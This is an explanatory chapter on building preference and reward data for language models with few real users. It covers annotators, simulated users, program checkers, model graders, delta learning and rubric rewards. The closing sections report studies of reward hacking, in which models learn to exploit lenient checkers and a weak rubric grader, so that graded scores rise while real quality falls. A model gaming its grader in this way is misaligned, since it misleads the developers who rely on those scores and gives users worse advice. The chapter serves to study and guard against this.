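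For training, the extra money is usually better spent on labeling new pairs than on having several people label the same pair. If a label is right with probability $q$ and its errors are random, its value for estimating what people prefer is roughly proportional to $(2q-1)^2$. If $q$ is estimated by agreement with the researchers, one triple-checked pair is worth $0.54^2$, or 0.29. Three pairs with one rater each are worth $3 \times 0.44^2$, or 0.58, which is twice as much for the same price. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, because the team reuses it for every model and a wrong label affects each evaluation. The team also needs several annotators to label some of the same pairs to find out who is careless.

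### Judging other people's questions

Annotators follow guidelines written by someone else, and those guidelines can have side effects on the model. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from telling annotators to reward humility about what the model didn't know.

NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their judgments got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts, while one trained on science judgments got 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style guidelines explain the lower score. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong, since a programmer who has to maintain the code might want the comments. But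 a buyer who mainly wants working code should write different instructions.

Such effects are hard to notice if the annotators who trained the model also evaluate it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this perilous, because a model can learn to exploit quirks in how a particular group judges. InstructGPT's second group of contractors partly guarded against this. A small team could go further by having a few of its real users compare the old and new models, since 400 votes are enough to detect a large difference.

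In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had people judge their own conversations, so nobody had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. Participants wrote a prompt, rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale, and then continued with the answer they liked best. They had no guidelines about what makes a good answer. This method gives a team with no users prompts as well as ratings. However, participants were writing to complete a paid task, and the researchers asked for two conversations about the participant's values, two on a controversial subject and only two on anything they liked. As a result, the collection has many conversations about abortion and religion, and is probably less useful to a team that wants ordinary requests for help.

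NVIDIA's guidelines and filters make sense when a question has a correct answer that some annotators will miss. PRISM's approach suits questions on which people differ because they want different things, since a guideline would replace their preferences with the buyer's.

### When annotators want different things

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, and the ranking of the 21 models depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 people from the whole group, the collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Most national groups in PRISM had fewer than 100 people, and a team that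 asks 100 people which model is best may get a different answer from another 100.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group included only men in the United States, its choice tended to suit the whole population less well than the choice of a representative group of the same size. But no choice suited everybody. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the answers to an opening prompt. With four models to choose from, chance would give 25%.

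Recruiting more varied annotators is only a partial solution, because they can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* demonstrates this with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These included religion and tradition as opposed to reason and social change, and economic and physical security as opposed to personal freedom. Choices varied widely within every country.

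The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards reason and personal freedom, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When they drew four answers from one model in the usual way, at least one leaned towards tradition for only 15% of prompts on average. So if the university buys 10,000 judgments on questions like these, annotators who want a traditional answer will have none to choose in about 8,500 of them. The data will understate how many people want such answers, however carefully the university recruits.

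One inexpensive remedy is to ask a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". When the researchers did this, the share of prompts with a traditional answer rose to 60%. In training experiments, answers from one model with this instruction taught preferences about values much better than PRISM's original answers from 21 models. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the values in each answer, and it was right 80–91% of the time on answers that people had labelled. But such errors don't easily explain so large a gap.

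The team used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in words, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. This lets other developers see where people disagree instead of treating disagreement as error.

A small team can use the same instruction when it prepares answers for its own annotators. The answers will be less typical of what its model writes by default, so the judgments will be a little less on-policy. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a question about coping with a bereavement, where one person wants a religious answer and another a secular one. The instruction would not help with the question about the landlord's deadline.

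### Questions that users rarely ask

The clearest advantage of annotators over users is that the buyer chooses the subject. It would take the university's page 1,000 days to collect 100 ratings of answers about disputes with landlords. Specialists, who could also look up the law, could deliver 100 triple-checked pairs within weeks, for $8,000 at the table's price.

Users also provide little help with safety, because most people never ask a dangerous question. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their ability to recognise harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues suggest having annotators search for a model's worst behaviour and adding what they find to the training data. They make a similar suggestion for questions with a false premise. InstructGPT sometimes accepted the premise because its training set contained few such questions.

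A general-purpose contract may leave out these cases. NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotation and told its annotators to skip any that remained, which also protected them from disturbing material. It also told them to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. A HelpSteer3 annotator would have had to flag and skip the question about the landlord's deposit, so a team whose users ask such questions has to commission those judgments separately.

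## Generated questions and simulated users

An annotation contract provides judgments, but the university still needs questions for its model to answer. A team that can't find suitable prompts in public collections such as WildChat can ask people to write some or generate them with a language model. It can also have a model play the user for a whole conversation.

### Questions from staff and from models

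OpenAI's contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT, and the university's staff could do the same. A housing adviser knows what students come in about and could probably write a hundred prompts in a day or two. But people who know a subject tend to ask unusually good questions about it. The adviser will mention when the tenancy ended, because the answer depends on it, but many tenants would leave that out.

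Developers can expand a small set of prompts by showing a language model a few examples, asking for new prompts of the same kind and discarding near-copies. The main risk is that the results become repetitive. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, explains that a model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose rare facts and styles. He associates this mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model. Mixing in human data, using several models and removing duplicates largely avoids this loss.

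Personas add variety to generated questions. A model asked to write a housing question as a first-year student will write about different problems than one asked to write as a doctoral student with two children. However, the developers choose the personas, so any group they forget will still be missing from the questions.

*Magpie* (2024) describes a method that needs neither examples nor personas. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. If developers give it only the marker that opens the user's turn, it continues the text by writing a user's message, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" They can then send that message to a model to get an answer. This is cheap, but the questions are ones the chat model predicts users would ask, which may not match what the university's students want to know.

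### What a simulated user needs

Single questions don't test how a model responds when someone corrects it or adds a detail. A simulated user is a model that reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message. The instructions for simulating the tenant might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out how to get a rental deposit back |
| Persona | A first-year student in a hurry, who writes short messages |
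| What the user knows | The dates and the amount, but not the law; gives the dates only when asked |
| When to stop | When the next step is clear, after two useless answers, or after five messages |

The goal given to a simulated user shouldn't contain too much detail. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulator with no goal is hard to direct, while one whose goal contains every detail just repeats the goal. The researchers settled on a short summary of what the user wants.

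The rule about knowledge matters most if the simulator also reacts to the answers. A simulated tenant who knows the law would object to an invented deadline that a real tenant would believe. A realistic simulated user must be able to make the same mistake, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did, so a separate judge with more information should score the answers.

Simulated conversations also need a length limit, because chat models playing users rarely end them. A limit of five user messages would cover 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

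### Prompting a simulator or training one

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model told to act as a user. But its developers have trained it to be helpful, clear and complete, which many users are not. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model on the users' side of WildChat. They removed near-duplicates, had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal, and trained a base version of Llama 3 8B to write each of the user's messages from the goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last answer. Training on about 344,000 conversations took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

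To test the result, called UserLM-8b, they measured how well it predicted what people had written in PRISM, a collection it hadn't trained on. The measure was perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. UserLM-8b scored 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Six further tests looked at behaviour.

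| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending conversations when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Leaving the assistant to answer the question | 39% | 94% | – |
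| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | – |

GPT-4o often failed to stay in its role. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked for help, GPT-4o usually tried to answer the question itself.

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant, with ten conversations per task. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones don't. That is plausible, but UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the information in the task and often added requirements that the task didn't include, such as a name for the function. Real users do these things too, but the experiment doesn't show how often, because no people attempted the same tasks.

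### Simulated users and people on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people playing the same role. It had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop customer-service tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, using the same assistant throughout. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it had higher success rates with most general-purpose chat models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

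The simulators made the assistant's job easier by being polite and giving details early. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also rated the assistant leniently. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness much higher than the people who had talked to it did.

UserLM-8b did badly here, scoring 62.0 on an index of similarity to people. The best general chat model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. UserLM-8b gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complex instructions. It had been trained on general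 chat with short goals, while these tasks gave the customer a detailed role. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that a simulator is realistic.

Better instructions may not fix a general chat model either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training on difficult behaviour looks more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training on 13 categories of realistic behaviour raised a simulator's score on τ-USI, a measure of multi-turn simulation, by 6.3 points without making the simulator uncooperative in scenarios that didn't call for it.

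Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulators substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching the model that simulated the customer changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

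In open-ended chat, the ranking of simulators is different again. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user made requests, reacted and gave background, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each group, and $M$ is the average of the two, the gap is

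$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

which is zero when the shares are identical. Two matched sets of real conversations had a gap of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators scored 0.246 and 0.411. UserLM-8b was the closest on writing, though it had trained on the collection that supplied the test. Part of the gap may also come from the assistant, since the real users were talking to older OpenAI models and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5.

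The groups also show what a simulator gets wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that real users send, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out. Choosing at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226. Combining two simulators with similar habits didn't help.

### Training an assistant against simulated users

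A team with few users needs to know whether training with a simulator makes a model better for people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulator. All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter chat model. Other language models judged the conversations with access to the user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant.

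The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, where an automatic judge checks each answer against a list of requirements. They also had 283 people compare some of the assistants on writing tasks. The table's last column gives wins against the untrained assistant.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met on WildBench | Wins, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Chat model playing a user | 53.6% | 50.6% |
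| Chat model, after a real opening message | 56.6% | not tested |
| Chat model with varied personas | 57.7% | not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

In the human results, which have a margin of error of about 4 points, the model detectably benefited from practice with the trained simulator but not with the simplest one. WildBench and the trained simulator's data both come from WildChat, so the human comparison is the fairer test, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the trained simulator's advantage over the simplest one was large for creative writing but not statistically significant for mathematics or coding, so a model for engineering students might gain much less.

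Suh and colleagues also tested assistants with simulators they had not practised with. The assistant that had practised with the simplest simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with the trained one. The assistant that had practised with the trained simulator scored 88.7 with the simplest simulator and 82.5 with the trained one. A team can run this check without any users by reserving one simulator for testing. Larger trained simulators produced better assistants, but using larger chat models to play users brought no significant gain.

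A simulator can also supply the ratings. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built one that writes a private reaction and a score from 1 to 5 before each message. WildChat contains no such scores, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations, including what the user wrote next. On 909 other conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's average scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a chat model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34. These correlations are too weak to make a single score reliable.

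Training on the simulator's scores raised the share of WildBench requirements that a small assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%. But training on scores from an ordinary chat model that played the user raised it to 40.5%. The difference is too small to favour either method, since the researchers trained only one assistant with each. Dropping the separate judge had a clearer benefit, cutting the computing needed by more than half.

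The ordinary chat model did much better here than in Suh and colleagues' human test. One reason may be that every conversation began with a real user's message, which also helped in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Another may be that no people judged the results. Their simplest simulator also raised the WildBench score, by 2.5 points, but people didn't notice an improvement. The university could start with a trained simulator, but it should ask people to compare the assistant before and after training with it.

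A team building a model for a national language has a harder task, because these simulators were trained on English conversations. The French site compar:IA could supply real messages for a French simulator, but most languages have no comparable collection.

### Matching generated prompts to real use

Even a small sample of real prompts can show how much a generated set differs from real use. Suppose the university has 1,000 generated prompts and 200 real ones from a trial with students. Someone sorts both sets by topic, and annotators mark the model's answers to the generated prompts as good or bad.

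| Topic | Share of generated prompts | Share of real prompts | Good answers to generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining coursework | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Writing and editing | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| University rules and deadlines | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Housing disputes | 0% | 5% | unknown |

Across the generated set, 83% of the answers are good. To estimate quality in real use, the university gives each answer the weight

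$$w_k = \frac{p_k}{g_k}$$

where $p_k$ and $g_k$ are the real and generated shares of its topic. An answer about coursework counts half, one about writing counts once, and one about rules counts 3.5 times. The three topics then contribute 27, 24 and 17.5 percentage points, or 68.5 in total. Dividing by the 95% of real prompts that they cover gives an estimate of 72%, well below the original 83%.

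Housing disputes have no weight because there are no answers about housing, so the formula would divide by zero. The model's performance on coursework doesn't show whether it invents legal deadlines. Overall quality would be 73.5% if all its housing answers were good and 68.5% if all were bad. The difference is only five points, even though the lower figure would mean complete failure for students with housing problems. New housing prompts are needed to find out how good the answers are, and the ten real ones are a good starting point for generating them.

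Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, since it now depends heavily on 100 answers about rules. The margin of error grows from about 2 points to 4. The real shares are uncertain too. With 200 real prompts, the 35% could easily be 28% or 42%. Generating a few hundred more prompts about rules would reduce the margin of error, but only more real prompts would make the shares more certain. A topic that makes up 1% of real use has a 13% chance of not appearing among 200 prompts, and then nobody would know to generate prompts about it.

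Real and generated prompts on the same topic can still differ in length, language and the kinds of errors they contain, such as misspellings, missing details and false assumptions, so the university should compare these too. If half of the real questions about deadlines don't name the course, but nearly all the generated ones do, the 50% in the table is probably too high. The university can divide that topic into complete and incomplete questions and reweight again, as long as the generated set contains enough incomplete ones.

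Word counts and shared vocabulary aren't enough for this comparison. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. Their comparison between two sets of real conversations is also worth copying. The university can split its 200 real prompts into random halves several times and measure how much the halves differ by chance. With so few prompts, it should use five or ten broad groups instead of 500.

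## Grading by programs and by other models

Realistic prompts are of little use until the model's answers to them are graded, and a short program can grade the answers to some prompts. Suppose an engineering student asks the university's model for the area under a curve, and the correct answer is 12. A program can find the final number in each reply, compare it with 12, and return a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Having few users matters least for questions like this because no person has to rate the replies.

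The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, calls it the dominant way to improve reasoning once a model has learned from text.

### Answers that a program can check

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes several kinds of check. For mathematics, a program tidies up the answer and compares it with a reference answer. For code, a program runs a set of tests and bases the reward either on the share that pass or on whether they all pass. For instructions about form, such as a word limit, a separate function checks each rule, and an answer earns the reward only if it follows every rule.

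The training algorithm, which builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. Each of the $G$ answers gets an advantage equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, the probability of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is less than 1% when $p$ is one half but 92% when $p$ is 1%. Problems that the model almost never solves are therefore nearly useless, even in large numbers. Very easy problems are little better, so the Olmo developers tried each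 prompt eight times before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and dropped those it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

The method needs fewer raters but uses a lot of computing. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 of the 28 servers only generated answers.

Somebody also has to supply the reference answers and tests. Where coding problems had no tests, the developers had language models write a solution and a set of tests. They kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This is a sensible way to get many problems with little effort, but if the solution and the tests contain the same mistake, a model trained on those tests will be rewarded for repeating it.

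### Where the checks stop

Only about 18% of requests from InstructGPT's customers were tasks that a program can grade. A program can check whether an answer about a landlord is under 200 words, but not whether the advice is good.

In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning models, programs checked the answers to about 80% of the prompts. For the rest, which were general chat, the developers used a model grader, a language model that scores answers in place of a person. They had found that training on format rules alone raised the score on IFEval, which tests such rules, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval. Mixing in the graded chat prompts kept both scores high.

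The mixture didn't protect chat scores indefinitely. The developers later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on a harder test of following explicit instructions, and from 72.5 to 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Its AlpacaEval score, which was 78.6 before any reinforcement learning, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. A model grades the answers in AlpacaEval, so people might not agree that they got worse, but there is no sign that more training on checkable tasks improved the model's conversation.

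The checking program can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions under rules written as computer code. The researchers could calculate the true reward for every answer, but trained the model on rewards from deliberately faulty checkers. One checker that gave credit too easily reduced the model's true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and the reduction was statistically significant in most. A second lenient checker reduced it more. The formula for the advantage would suggest this result. A checker that rejects some correct answers at random slows learning, but one that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer gives that kind a positive advantage whenever other answers fail.

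### Asking a model to compare answers

For questions that no program can grade, the university can use a model grader to build preference pairs. It samples, say, four answers to each prompt from its own model, then gives the grader the prompt, two of the answers and instructions on what to look for. The grader picks the better answer, and the university uses the resulting pairs to train its model with DPO or to build a reward model.

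The order of the answers can affect the verdict. If the grader favours whichever answer comes first, the Bradley-Terry formula needs an extra term $b$ for that advantage:

$$P(A \text{ preferred when shown first}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B + b))}$$

If the two answers are equally good and $b$ is 0.4, the grader picks A 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The university should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep only the pairs where the same answer wins both times. If the grader reports probabilities, averaging the log-odds for A across the two orders cancels $b$ exactly.

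Comparing every pair of four answers in both orders takes 12 requests per prompt, while scoring each answer separately takes four. For 10,000 prompts at a cent per request, the comparisons cost $1,200 and the separate scores cost $400. Scoring separately also keeps the order of the answers from affecting the grades, but the grader then has nothing to compare an answer with.

Lambert traces this kind of training to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and uses for its Claude models. Its developers wrote a list of principles, such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. In the first stage, the model criticised its own answers against these principles and rewrote them, and the developers trained it on the final versions. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fit a principle. These choices replaced human preferences in otherwise ordinary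 RLHF. People still wrote the principles, but they did so once instead of judging every pair of answers.

The method has spread largely because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Model judgments can cost more in practice. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or nearly 4 cents per prompt. One human rater per pair, at the $2.67 estimated earlier for long answers, would have cost about $720,000.

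But a million cheap verdicts can all be wrong in the same way. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while machine preferences have low noise and high bias. Suppose the university wants to know how often a new version of its model beats the old one. If each of $n$ votes comes from a judge whose average verdict is off by $b$, the expected squared error is about

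$$b^2 + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

More votes reduce only the second term. If a grader is biased by 3 percentage points, even an unlimited number of its votes would be no more accurate than about 280 independent votes from unbiased people.

The university also has to check whether it may train on the verdicts. Companies that sell access to closed models often forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models, and a grader's verdicts count as output. The terms differ between companies and change over time, so the university should read the current version and ask the company if its case is unclear. Using an open model as the grader avoids the provider's terms of service, but the model's licence may contain its own restrictions.

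### Preference pairs without a grader

Delta learning produces preference pairs without anyone comparing the answers. The developers send each prompt to a larger and a smaller model from the same family and label the larger model's answer as the better one. The label is right more often than not.

Geng and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from the version trained only on example answers. They kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the pairs that GPT-4o had judged with pairs from small models. The table gives the average over 11 tests and the score on the only one that compares open-ended chat.

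| Preference pairs | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The best set of small-model pairs worked as well as Tülu 3's own data, and generating its answers took about 6% as much computing. Models trained on either set average 66.1 with AlpacaEval excluded, even though the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 57.5. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the same small-model answers. Its choices matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9, so paying for a judge brought no benefit there.

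A simpler experiment shows how a model can go further than the examples it is trained on. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. When Geng and colleagues trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had trained the model to add headings, and the pairs set no limit on how many.

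Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a simplified model, where each system is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the model in training, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the models that write the preferred and rejected answers. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training can then improve the model if

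$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. Suppose the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at only 0.3 and 0.1. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student can still improve as long as $s$ is below 0.09. If the errors are unrelated and the space has many dimensions, $s$ will usually be close to zero.

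That last assumption probably holds less well for language models, since they learn from much the same text. If the student has some fault and the larger teacher has more of it, training will make the student's fault worse.

The size of the quality gap between the two models also matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the quality of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. Both answers in those pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good answers.

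The recipe suits a team with few users because it needs only prompts and two downloadable models. But both answers in each pair are off-policy, so they can't reveal a fault that only the university's own model has.

### How Olmo 3 combines the two

The developers of Olmo 3 trained its chat model on about 260,000 preference pairs, none of which were judged by a person. They first tried to update the data from their previous model, OLMo 2, by using newer models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them. The next table shows the results of training an early 7-billion-parameter version on each set. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning problems.

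| Preference pairs | Average of nine tests | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

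Better models and a better judge brought no overall improvement. The developers think the answers had become too similar in quality, and the gains from adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer support that explanation. *Olmo 3* presents the last row as evidence that the two kinds of pair complement each other. That may be true, but more than two-thirds of the improvement over delta learning alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, and the average gain on the other eight tests is about one point.

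For the reasoning model, the developers used delta learning alone, because few open models show their reasoning and a judge would have had little variety to choose from. They trained the model to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B to answers from Qwen3 0.6B. An early version had an average score of 70.3. Training it to imitate the larger model's answers lowered the score to 64.5, but training it instead to prefer those answers to the smaller model's raised the score to 72.9.

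Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while mathematics scores kept improving beyond that. A team should therefore test several amounts, even if it can generate pairs almost for free.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks a judgment into criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met. Developers usually write a separate rubric for each prompt, or have a model write it. Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to turn a science question and its reference answer into 7 to 20 weighted criteria, including some that penalise common mistakes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early paper on the method.

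Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula for turning the marks into a reward. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader thinks it applies and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the university writes the rubric below for the question about the deposit. Answer A asks where the tenant lives and lists the papers to collect, answer B only recommends a lawyer, and answer C covers everything, but it cites a made-up law.

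| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the tenant lives | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists the papers to collect | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains what to do if the landlord refuses | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The rubric correctly ranks A first. But C gets twice the reward of B, although B is safer advice, so the university may want a heavier penalty for inventing a law. If the grader doesn't detect that the law is invented, C gets the full reward of 1.0 and training will favour invented laws.

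Grading with a rubric is also slower than a simple comparison. *PaperGym* notes that rubric rewards need several requests to the grader for every answer, and reinforcement learning produces many answers.

### When the model learns to please the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in rubric scores is real. They work at Scale AI, which sells human annotation, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses in machine grading, but their method is careful. They first compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models from different companies. The graded answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet trained on rubrics. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the grader marked as met but the panel did not.

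| Grader | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The graders' errors mostly favour the model being graded, which is more dangerous than erring against it. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, did nearly as well as one six times its size, so a small team can have a decent grader if it chooses well. But GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited almost twice as many criteria in science as in medicine, so a grader that works in one subject needs testing again in another.

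The researchers then trained the Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w$ is its weight.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share of false progress rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Random grading errors can make a criterion newly credited, so newly credited criteria contain more mistakes than the full set, which helps explain the high starting figures. The rise is better evidence than those figures that the model was learning to exploit GPT-4o-mini. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

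HealthBench, an outside medical test, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the grader's own scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

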